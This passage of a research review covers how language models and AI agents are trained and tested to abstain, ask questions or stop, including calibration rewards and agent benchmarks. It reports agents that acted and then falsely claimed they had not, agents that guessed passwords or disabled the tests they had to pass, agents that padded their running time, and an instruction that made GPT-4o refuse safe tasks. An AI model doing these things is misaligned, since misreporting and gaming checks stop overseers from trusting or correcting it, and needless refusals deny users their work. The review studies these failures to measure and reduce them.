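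Models trained with different penalties can also be used in sequence, starting with the most cautious and moving to the next whenever one abstains. On MATH, a sequence of all five models got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the model trained without a penalty got 91.1%. The last model in the sequence almost never abstains, so the sequence answered the remaining 10% of problems incorrectly. Leaving that model out would reduce the number of errors.

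### One model told the penalty

A single model that adjusted to a stated penalty would be more convenient than five separate ones. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH, drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and including it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties.

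They suggest that the changing penalty acts partly as noise in training. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward is the same as if L were always 3.6. Training can therefore settle on one policy suited to the average penalty instead of learning a separate policy for each of the five penalties.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team led by ByteDance researchers, had a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with thresholds drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. The model barely responded to the stated threshold and abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. The averaging explanation may partly account for this, since the penalty grows so steeply as the threshold nears 100% that the average penalty is infinite.

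Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. Raising the threshold reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points. In a control, the prompts stated the same thresholds but the reward always used 75%, and coverage fell by 2.2 points. The small response to the stated threshold therefore didn't require a reward that changed with it.

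Moon used worked examples instead of rewards to teach OLMo 3 7B when to answer. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a line asking for a reply of only a few words, that version answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5%.

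### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can instead reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give an answer and a confidence q. The reward is

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting p, which earns it p² on average. A more reliable answer therefore always has a higher expected reward. Che and colleagues point out that the Brier score alone would not guarantee this. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but it could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

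Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as the 63.0% from training on correctness alone, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On other question sets, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 40 for the original model.

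Wu and colleagues show that the reward Damani and colleagues used is closely related to the error penalty. If a model states 70% confidence, a user who applies a threshold will accept the answer when the threshold is below 70% and discard it, treating it as an abstention, when the threshold is above 70%. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 then gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, so training a model to state honest confidence trains it for every threshold at once.

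In their experiments, the method worked where stating a random threshold had failed. On 100 very hard competition problems, it reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.56 with ordinary training to 0.18, and accuracy rose slightly, from 36% to 40%. The model had trained only on mathematics, but its calibration error on SimpleQA's factual questions also fell, from 0.82 for the original model to 0.46. It got only 6% of those questions right, and with an error of 0.46 its stated confidence is still far too unreliable to compare directly with a threshold.

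### Should the price be inside the model or outside it?

Researchers disagree about whether to train a model for a particular penalty for wrong answers, or to have it report the probability that its answer is right and let ordinary software use the penalty to decide whether to give the answer. In theory the two approaches are equivalent if the probability is accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that training for one penalty is easier in practice, because the model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below a single threshold.

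Their best evidence is a comparison on MATH. They trained a model to state its confidence, following Damani and colleagues, and used its answer only when that confidence reached the threshold for each penalty. The models trained for a single penalty scored 1.5 points more per hundred problems at L = 1 and 18.6 points more at L = 10. With no penalty, the two approaches scored about the same.

Part of that gap comes from poor calibration, which a developer could correct. At L = 10 the threshold was 91%, and the confidence-reporting model answered only 45% of problems and scored about 17 points per hundred. With the 83% threshold meant for L = 5, it would have scored about 23. That change would have closed about a third of the gap with the model trained at L = 10, which scored 35.

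Che and colleagues favour an outside threshold, applied after training, because a model that must always answer in training cannot learn to stop answering. They rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for correct answers and accurate confidence. On the same mix of questions that had led the model to stop answering, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy and calibration also improved.

Terven and colleagues compared trained policies with two outside filters. The simple filter prompts the original Qwen3-14B to judge whether its answer is true and converts the response into a calibrated probability. The learned selector is a version of the model that they trained on 8,000 graded answers to recognise correct ones. The table averages results at the 65% and 85% thresholds and gives scores in points per hundred questions on their scale. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that they did not use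 for training or calibration.

| Method | Coverage on TriviaQA | Error rate among answers | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four reinforcement-learning set-ups | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. It also took less computing, about 0.6 hours per training run compared with 2 hours for reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove reinforcement learning is worse, since its results varied widely between runs and a larger budget might have helped. On NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that never answers.

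An outside threshold can fail when the questions differ from those used to calibrate it. Moon's thresholds, calibrated on TriviaQA, did badly on PopQA's more obscure questions. At L = 3, they scored about 0.28 points per question below a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply. Thresholds calibrated on PopQA were too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat that prompt at L = 1. Calibrating on easy questions and using the system on hard ones is therefore the more dangerous mistake.

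Models trained with a built-in penalty for wrong answers may cope better with new kinds of questions, although the evidence is limited. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on short medical questions and tested them on long descriptions of patients. At L = 5, 87.0% of the model's answers to the short questions were right, as were 85.7% of its answers about the long descriptions. Both figures are above the 83.3% threshold, but the model answered only 7% of the short questions and 6% of the long ones.

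Training a model for a particular price makes most sense when errors are very harmful, the price is stable and the developer has plenty of questions with checkable answers. A threshold applied outside the model is more practical when users face different prices, because the developer can change one number instead of training another model. Setting the threshold requires graded answers to the kind of question users ask, though perhaps not many. In Moon's test of OLMo 3 at L = 3, a threshold set with 100 graded answers lost 0.04 points per question, while one set with 200 gained 0.02 and one set with 2,540 gained 0.04.

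## Agent tasks in which not acting can be the right answer

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, so if it acts when it should have abstained, it can delete a file, send money or cancel a booking. A chatbot that should have abstained gives a wrong answer, which the user can ignore. An agent also has to decide at every step whether to continue, and the reason to stop may appear only after several steps have gone well.

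Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel her flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds that the next one has no window seats, and tells her that it could not rebook. Its report is accurate, but she now has no flight. Looking up the seats first would have taken almost no time.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes two further difficulties. If an agent guesses at the second step, every later step may build on that guess. The agent also usually leaves no record that it guessed, so nobody gets a chance to object.

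### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

The benchmark *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and abstain from the other, which differs in a single detail. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. It should stop if the file's data list the year as 2024 but the official registry lists it as 2025.

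An agent can have eight kinds of reason to stop. It can detect five before it uses any tool: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting requirements, unusually high stakes, and the lack of a necessary tool. The other three arise during the task, when a tool fails, two pieces of evidence conflict, or a new risk appears.

To grade a task, a program checks whether the agent took a critical action, such as sending a transfer, and a language model judges whether the final reply declined the task or asked for clarification. On tasks that change something, the agent passes only if both its actions and its reply are right. On tasks that call only for a report, passing depends only on the reply.

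The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent both acts where it should and abstains where it should. An agent that always acts or always abstains scores 0. If an agent ignores the content and acts with probability a, it passes a pair with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Models that completed a task were no more likely, and if anything slightly less likely, to abstain correctly from its twin.

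Agents did worst when the reason to stop was conflicting evidence, with an average paired accuracy of 28%, and best when it was a missing tool, at 67%. When the reason emerged during the task, 74% of the failures were cases where the agent carried on after a tool had already shown it the reason.

### Abstaining after the damage is done

When the models should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they held back from the critical action but didn't say so, leaving the user without a result or an explanation. In 19.7%, they neither held back nor declined.

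The remaining 115 runs (2.6%) are the most troubling because the agent acted and then claimed to have abstained. A judge who read only the replies would have passed all of them. The check on actions caught 98, and the other 17 were on tasks where only the reply counts. GPT-5.1 falsely claimed to have abstained in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that change something.

Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

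An agent that falsely reports that it didn't act can also make a reversible action permanent. For example, a customer who believes a payment was never sent has no reason to call the bank to try to reverse it.

### The price of a lost pair

Paired accuracy penalises every mistake equally. An agent loses credit for the pair whether it asks a needless question about a file or makes an unauthorised transfer.

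Paired accuracy hides a difference between the top two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly 90.5% of the time and abstained correctly 65.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired accuracy, 59.4%, but it acted correctly 76.5% of the time and abstained correctly 79.0% of the time. If failing to abstain does H times as much harm as failing to complete a task, the average harm per pair is 0.095 + 0.346H for Gemini and 0.235 + 0.21H for Opus. The two are about level at H = 1, but at H = 10 the harm is 3.6 for Gemini and 2.3 for Opus.

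Half the tasks in the benchmark call for abstention, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only one task in 20 did, H would have to exceed about 20 for Opus to be the better choice. This calculation counts a silent halt as being as harmful as a wrong action, so it somewhat overstates the harm from both models. A company choosing between the two should estimate how often its own tasks contain a reason to stop, as well as how much harm the agent could do by missing it.

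### Newer models

The strongest models in that comparison date from the spring of 2026. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on their own 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, but in one the researchers altered the environment to make the request impossible to fulfil. GPT-6 Astra passed 70.0% of the pairs. This result can't be compared directly with the 59.5% on *AgentAbstain* because the tasks differ, and with only 60 pairs the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

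Results also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, memory and tools and controls when a run ends. With a basic harness, the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna passed 48.3% of the pairs. After Luo and colleagues repeatedly revised the harness in response to failures, the model passed 70.0%, at an estimated cost per task 85% below GPT-6 Astra's. They kept a revision only if it didn't lower the abstention rate on impossible tasks or the share of pairs passed, so they never had to decide how many completed tasks a correct abstention is worth. The revised harness also raised the paired scores of 19 other models by an average of 12.5 points.

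Three of the same researchers had earlier adapted existing shopping, terminal and question-answering tests to make some tasks impossible. According to *AgentAbstain*, that work measures how quickly agents stop as well as whether they do. Measuring speed accounts for wasted steps, which paired accuracy leaves out.

### Tests that reward only finishing

Most agent benchmarks score the share of tasks that the agent completes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian show that this can discourage agents from checking before they act. On the database tasks in AgentBench, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, an agent that takes extra turns to check may hit the step limit and get no credit. They also cite a finding that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's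 credit card details.

These tests therefore reward guessing just as accuracy scoring does, except that the guesses can now do damage.

Adding impossible tasks helps only if the grader can distinguish a reasoned decision to stop from an empty reply. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that a trivial agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a widely used agent test, because the grader checked only whether the outcome matched the expected one. An agent that does nothing therefore passes any task where the expected outcome is no change.

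Other designs directly measure whether an agent stops. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes FeasiGen, which removes a tool that the task needs and counts how often the agent continues anyway. It also describes HopRefusalBench, which tests multi-step searches and records running out of budget separately from deciding to stop.

### Giving a blocked agent a way out

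In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what coding agents do when something outside their control blocks the work. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults, such as making the source folder read-only. For each fault, they defined the evidence that should convince an agent that it needs outside help, so they could measure what the agent did after seeing that evidence.

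When only a person could fix a fault, agents had enough evidence to stop after an average of 7.5 steps, but then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. In 34.0% of runs, they continued until the 80-step budget ran out. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every request of this kind that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

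Adding a tool that let agents hand the problem to a person reduced the number of later calls to 17.5, the share of runs that exhausted the budget to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents could already end a run honestly by reporting that they had not verified the work, so the improvement came from offering and explaining a more suitable way to stop.

In ten of roughly 1,600 runs with temporary faults, the tool also led the agent to call for help when retrying would have worked. Nine of these involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The benefit looks much larger than the loss, but the experiment had far more permanent faults than temporary ones. The balance could be different in a workplace where most faults clear on their own.

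In another experiment, they added a reminder for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom used the tool. The reminder appeared when the evidence had built up, and it raised handoffs from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs. Each accepted handoff triggered an automatic repair of the environment, and the share of tasks completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. That is about 1.8 extra handoffs for each extra completed task, so the reminder is worthwhile if a completed task is worth more than about 1.8 interruptions.

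Giving a model permission to stop does not by itself enable it to judge when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studies agents that keep querying sources they have judged useless. In that study, permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but regardless of the evidence it had found. Moon's small models responded similarly to the line that let them reply "I abstain".

### Blocking the action from outside

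Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use ordinary software to decide when an agent should stop. Before each tool call, it checks that the agent has all the required details and that the system is in the expected state. A separate language model, which cannot see the agent's reasoning, judges whether the user has authorised the action. If a check fails, the software blocks the call and the agent asks for the missing detail, runs one limited check or hands over to a person.

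They tested it with seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones, and compared it with simply telling the agent to be careful. The table shows two of the models.

| Model and safeguard | Hazardous actions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 53.3% | 19 of 24 |
| GPT-4o, instruction | 83.3% | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-4o, checkpoint | 90.0% | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 61.7% | 7 of 24 |
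| Claude Opus 4.6, instruction | 75.8% | 2 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, checkpoint | 90.0% | 19 of 24 |

The instruction made GPT-4o nearly useless, because the model kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the instruction, GPT-4o blocked 30 percentage points more of the hazardous actions but completed 75 points fewer of the safe tasks. If half of all requests are hazardous, the instruction is worthwhile only when a hazardous action does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If one request in 20 is hazardous, it must do more than 47.5 times as much harm. The same instruction made three other models, GPT-5.4-mini and two versions of Gemini, more useful, so developers need to test its effect on each model.

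The checkpoint did better on both counts, though Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call their evidence preliminary. They designed the checks and the scenarios around the same three kinds of gap. Someone also has to specify in advance which details each tool requires and which actions need approval, which they expect to become a burden for a company with hundreds of tools.

### Tests in which the agent can ask

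When an agent can ask a person questions, a test also has to decide how to score the questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), removes or obscures three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A simulated colleague supplies a missing piece if the agent asks about it specifically, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The missing pieces are hard to guess, so an agent can seldom succeed by luck.

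When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three tries. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, and it uncovered only 23% of the missing information.

Newer models do much better. In an early December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. Scale Labs doesn't label the score in this ranking, and the older models' figures differ from the combined results it gives elsewhere, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the original study.

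Trinh and colleagues grade the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Suppose a task has k gaps and the agent asks n questions, r of which each close a different gap. Ask-F1 is then

2r/(n + k).

An agent that closes four of five gaps with 50 questions scores 8/55, or 14.5%. One more question raises the score, on average, if its chance of closing a gap is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 40% should therefore ask any question with a better than 20% chance of closing a gap, while an agent scoring 80% should ask only those with a better than 40% chance. This threshold rises as the agent improves, although the colleague's time is worth the same in both cases.

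The training reward was simpler. The agent earns 0.3 points for a useful question, loses 0.1 for a useless or repeated one, and at the end earns points equal to the share of gaps it closed. With four gaps, a useful question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of closing a gap exceeds 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this reward got better at asking questions and at solving the tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa.

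Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure the value of each question by the decision it affects. Their agents plan delivery routes or staff rotas, for example, while an operator knows facts missing from the records. A program calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing each fact. Some facts are paired with another that sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. In one task, for instance, two vehicles have return deadlines, but only one of the deadlines changes the best route.

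A fact can change the result and still not be worth asking about if it leaves the best decision unchanged. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of one syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. The value of asking also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task involving vehicles, not knowing the first vehicle's deadline could make the plan 35% worse than the best one if the agent knows only what is in the records, but less than 1% worse if it also knows all the other missing facts.

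Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they barely distinguished between the two. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

The table sets out what each scheme charges. A wrong action is one that the agent takes when it should have stopped or asked.

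| Scheme | Needless question or stop | Missed question or stop | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary completion score | extra steps, or the whole task if the agent stops | nothing after a lucky guess, otherwise the task | the task, the same as for stopping |
| *AgentAbstain* and Luo and colleagues | the pair | the pair | the pair |
| Chen and colleagues | the repair, if the fault would have cleared | wasted steps | a separate count of unsafe requests |
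| Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | 4.2 points of usability | 0.8 points of safety | 0.8 points of safety |
| Trinh and colleagues, share of tasks solved | nothing | the task | the task |
| Trinh and colleagues, training reward with four gaps | 0.1 points | 0.55 points | nothing further |
| Tang and colleagues | nothing, up to a limit of 15 replies | the resulting loss in the plan, up to 1 | 1 if the plan is unworkable |

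The checkpoint's rates of missed stops and needless stops have different denominators, because there were five times as many hazardous scenarios as safe ones. Anyone who averaged the two rates would count a needless stop five times as heavily as a missed one, probably without intending to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian advise reporting the rates side by side.

### When a question is worth asking

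None of these schemes charges for the time of the person who replies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, build that charge into the decision. The agent estimates the value of the best action it could take now. For each question it might ask, it also estimates how likely each reply is and how good its best action would be after that reply. It should ask if

expected value after the reply − value of acting now > person's time + delay.

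Suppose an editor tells her assistant to get rid of the old photograph of a bridge. Two photographs fit that description, and the assistant is 90% sure which one she means. Answering a question would take her a minute, and she would give up two more minutes of her time to avoid the wait. Asking her is therefore as bad for her as losing three minutes.

If getting rid of a photograph means moving it to an archive, she can fix a mistake in two minutes. Asking would save her an average of 10% of two minutes, or 0.2 minutes, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. Even if it had no idea which photograph she meant, asking would save only one minute.

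If a mistake would delete the only copy of a photograph, replacing it takes ten hours, or 600 minutes. With a 10% chance of a mistake, asking first saves an hour on average. Since asking takes three minutes, the assistant should ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 3/600, or 0.5%.

Suppose the assistant has nobody to ask, and doing the job correctly saves the editor five minutes. The error penalty L is 2/5 = 0.4 for archiving and 600/5 = 120 for deleting, so the confidence threshold is 29% for archiving and 99.2% for deleting. At 90% confidence, the assistant should archive the photograph but not delete it, and no single penalty for wrong actions could produce both decisions.

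Dong and colleagues tested the rule in a guessing game with different stakes. A correct guess was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a patient's disease. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than 1 percentage point for an animal, or 0.1 percentage points for a disease. Across four kinds of task, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method relies on the model's own estimates of what the user wants, so an overconfident model will underestimate the value of asking questions.

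The worked example also assumes a helpful reply. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which people played the operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated operator's. If 43% of the editor's replies were this unhelpful, asking before a deletion would save about 34 minutes instead of 60. Asking would still be worthwhile in this case, but might not be in a closer one. Tests with a simulated person may therefore overstate the value of asking.

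The quality of the agent's message also affects how much time the person needs. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate more than 3,000 requests for help, and 25.9% lacked something important. In almost all of these, the agent named the obstacle but didn't say clearly what it had already done or checked, so whoever took over would have to find out.

### Reversibility and the price of a wrong action

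An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Let s be the chance of that, u the cost of undoing the action and D the damage if it stands. The expected loss from a wrong action is then

su + (1 − s)D.

Suppose the editor notices a wrongly archived photograph nine times in ten and fixes the mistake in two minutes. Otherwise the newspaper prints the wrong picture, and the correction takes an hour. The expected loss from a mistake is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 minutes instead of two. If asking loses three minutes, the assistant should now ask when the chance of a mistake is above 3/7.8, or 38%.

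Agents do not seem to take reversibility into account unprompted. On *AgentAbstain*, models declined or asked for clarification in 63.0% of the runs where they should have abstained from changing something, and in 62.0% of those where they should have abstained from giving a report. Seven of the 17 models declined less often when the task involved a change. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks, but a model that weighed reversibility should show a gap of more than one percentage point.

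Making an action reversible is often better than asking about it. If the newspaper's delete command moved photographs to a bin for 30 days, the assistant could act at once, and a mistake would take up two minutes of the editor's time, provided she noticed it within the 30 days. Changing the order of the steps can also reduce the expected loss without interrupting anyone. If there is a 20% chance that no suitable seat is left, and being stranded would cost the traveller $500, checking before cancelling saves her $100 on average. When a seat is available, a test that scores only the final outcome gives the agent no credit for checking first, so the test should include cases in which no seat is available.

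### Free questions and forbidden ones

If asking a question loses no points, an agent should ask whenever a reply might improve its decision, however slightly. At L = 3 and 99% confidence, a question that settles the matter still raises the expected score by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points. A system trained under this rule would learn to ask about everything, which could take longer than doing the job by hand.

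The models Trinh and colleagues tested mostly had the opposite problem. Asking more questions would not have lowered the share of tasks they solved, yet the two GPT models uncovered at most 27% of the gaps. Letting models ask without a penalty removes a reason not to ask, but it doesn't help them notice that something is missing.

A limit on the number of questions only partly substitutes for a price. Under a limit of 15, the agent can ask 14 questions without charge even when the person is busy, but can't ask a sixteenth even when a great deal depends on it. A charge for each question lets the agent ask more when the stakes are high, but may encourage it to pack several questions into one. Tang and colleagues' simulated operator prevents this by asking the agent to be more specific if a question covers more than three things. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information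 Reasoning* (2026) instead charges by message length, with no charge up to a word limit and then a charge that rises steadily to 1 at twice that limit.

An agent that isn't allowed to ask questions must either guess or give up. If giving up scores no better than a wrong action, it should guess. If wrong actions are penalized heavily, it should often give up, even on some tasks that a quick reply could have let it complete. In the photograph example, the assistant would not delete the picture even if it were 90% confident it had the right one, although the editor could have told it in a minute which one she meant.

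## Experiments with agents that face time limits

Agent tests often limit how many steps an agent may take or how many questions it may ask. With a limit in seconds, thinking also uses up the available time, so longer reasoning may produce a better decision that arrives too late to matter.

### When the late answers are the valuable ones

Barazandeh and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the chip designer Arm, measured this trade-off in a simulated laboratory that rejects a sample by default if the answer is late. A language model sees up to five measurements before it decides. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns almost nothing, so the error penalty L is 1. Because the researchers specified the whole process, they could calculate the exact probability that each sample was good and score every answer by its expected value.

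They ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in a fast mode, which answers directly, and a thinking mode, which reasons first. Over 1,200 decisions, they measured regret, the average shortfall from the best possible decision, without counting the time the model took to answer. Thinking cut regret from 0.268 to 0.057 points. Most of fast mode's regret (0.189 points) came from asking for more work on a sample when accepting it was best. The schedule left no time for more work, but the model had to infer that from the durations in the prompt. Thinking reduced regret partly because it helped the model notice this.

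A short deadline removed nearly all of thinking's advantage. In another 600 decisions, where the model could only accept or reject, the limit was either 60 seconds or 2.1 seconds. At 60 seconds, thinking scored 0.123 points more per decision than fast mode. At 2.1 seconds, it scored only 0.005 more, because 54.5% of the thinking answers arrived in time, compared with 98.8% of the fast ones.

The value a mode adds per decision is the share of answers that arrive on time multiplied by the average gain of those on-time answers. The gain is the value of the answer minus the value of the fallback, so "reject" has a gain of zero here. Suppose that half of the answers arrive on time, and that the average gain is 0.05 points for on-time answers and 0.35 for late ones. The laboratory receives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 points per decision, because the fallback replaces the late answers. An evaluator might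 instead use the average gain of all answers, which is 0.2, and estimate 0.1 points per decision.

If a is the share of answers that arrive on time, and all answers are usable, the overestimate is

a(1 − a) × (average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers).

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is the negative of the covariance between punctuality and gain. The product is accurate only if late and on-time answers are equally valuable on average, or if all or none of the answers arrive on time.

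To measure the error, the researchers collected answers to 1,200 new decisions with 60 seconds allowed, then checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline. About 45% of the answers produced with thinking would have met it. Those answers gained 0.051 points on average, while the late ones gained 0.251. Multiplying the on-time share by the average gain across all thinking answers predicts a gain of 0.073 points per decision, but thinking would have gained 0.023 under the deadline. Comparing only similar decisions lowers the prediction to 0.047, which is still twice the gain under the deadline.

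In thinking mode, the model can choose to skip thinking, and it did so for 96% of its on-time answers. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking gained 0.53 points on average, and none of them arrived within 2.1 seconds. The model may have thought longest about the decisions where an answer mattered most, so the pattern doesn't prove that thinking caused the gain.

In a repeat on 300 new decisions, the product again overstated the value of thinking, but the repeat did not confirm that fast mode delivers more at 2.1 seconds. The direction of the error also depends on the fallback. When the researchers rescored the answers as if a late answer led to accepting the sample, the product understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

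The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no detectable deadline effect. Its advantage from thinking grew by 0.015 points between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines, with a confidence interval from −0.013 to 0.045, so an effect of a few hundredths of a point is still possible. Thinking may have had little to add because Sonnet's direct answers were already about as good as Haiku's reasoned ones.

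The best model can depend on the deadline. On 480 decisions that included many hard ones, Sonnet's direct answers scored 0.284 points with a 2.1-second deadline, while those of the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.047. With no deadline, Opus's answers scored 0.454.

### Delays that the agent doesn't cause

To measure the effect of a busy server, Barazandeh and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The server's total output tripled, but the share of thinking answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. All the direct answers still arrived in time.

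The average thinking answer took 48 seconds longer on the busy server. Eight of those seconds passed before the first word appeared, and the other 40 came from slower writing, because the requests shared the processor. A tester who excuses only time in the queue would therefore blame the model for most of a delay that the server caused.

One remedy is to request a direct answer and a reasoned one together, and to use the direct answer if the reasoned one is late. On recorded answers, this earned 0.008 points more per decision than the better of the two modes alone, but it was 1.78 times as expensive as requesting only the reasoned answer. A live trial was inconclusive.

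### Can agents control their own running time?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to work on tasks for the full time requested. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the benchmarks' time limits, and gave each agent three separate runs per task. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Codex is OpenAI's harness for its models, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

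| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Early | Late | Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. The difference between the models persisted when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns. The instruction asked for a full period of work, so a small overrun was harmless here, but under a hard deadline it would be a timeout. A user with a firm deadline should ask for less time than is available.

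An agent can also finish at the requested time without using that time productively. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 slept after appearing to finish and 74 went back over earlier work. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest time request as with the shortest. Rewarding agents for using all the time would therefore often reward padding.

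The agents also tended to overestimate how long a task would take. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median running times without a time limit were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. If Sol acted on such a forecast with ten minutes left, it would over-abstain, declining many tasks it could finish.

### Warning that the budget will run out

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the opposite bias in models' estimates of the budget they still needed, mostly measured in tokens. They recorded runs by five models on puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They replayed each run up to each step and asked the same model to estimate how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task type. The two studies used different models,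 units and tasks, so a developer can't safely apply one correction to all of an agent's estimates.

The warnings also came late. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, which leaves little time for anyone else to take over.

Even so, the warnings have some value. If software had ended each run at the first "impossible", it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of all runs fail, stopping early saves the tokens of 14 to 32 failed runs per hundred runs and loses 1.6 to 4.2 successes. It is then worthwhile only if a success is worth less than the tokens used by about three failed runs, at the least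 favourable combination of those figures, or by 20, at the most favourable.

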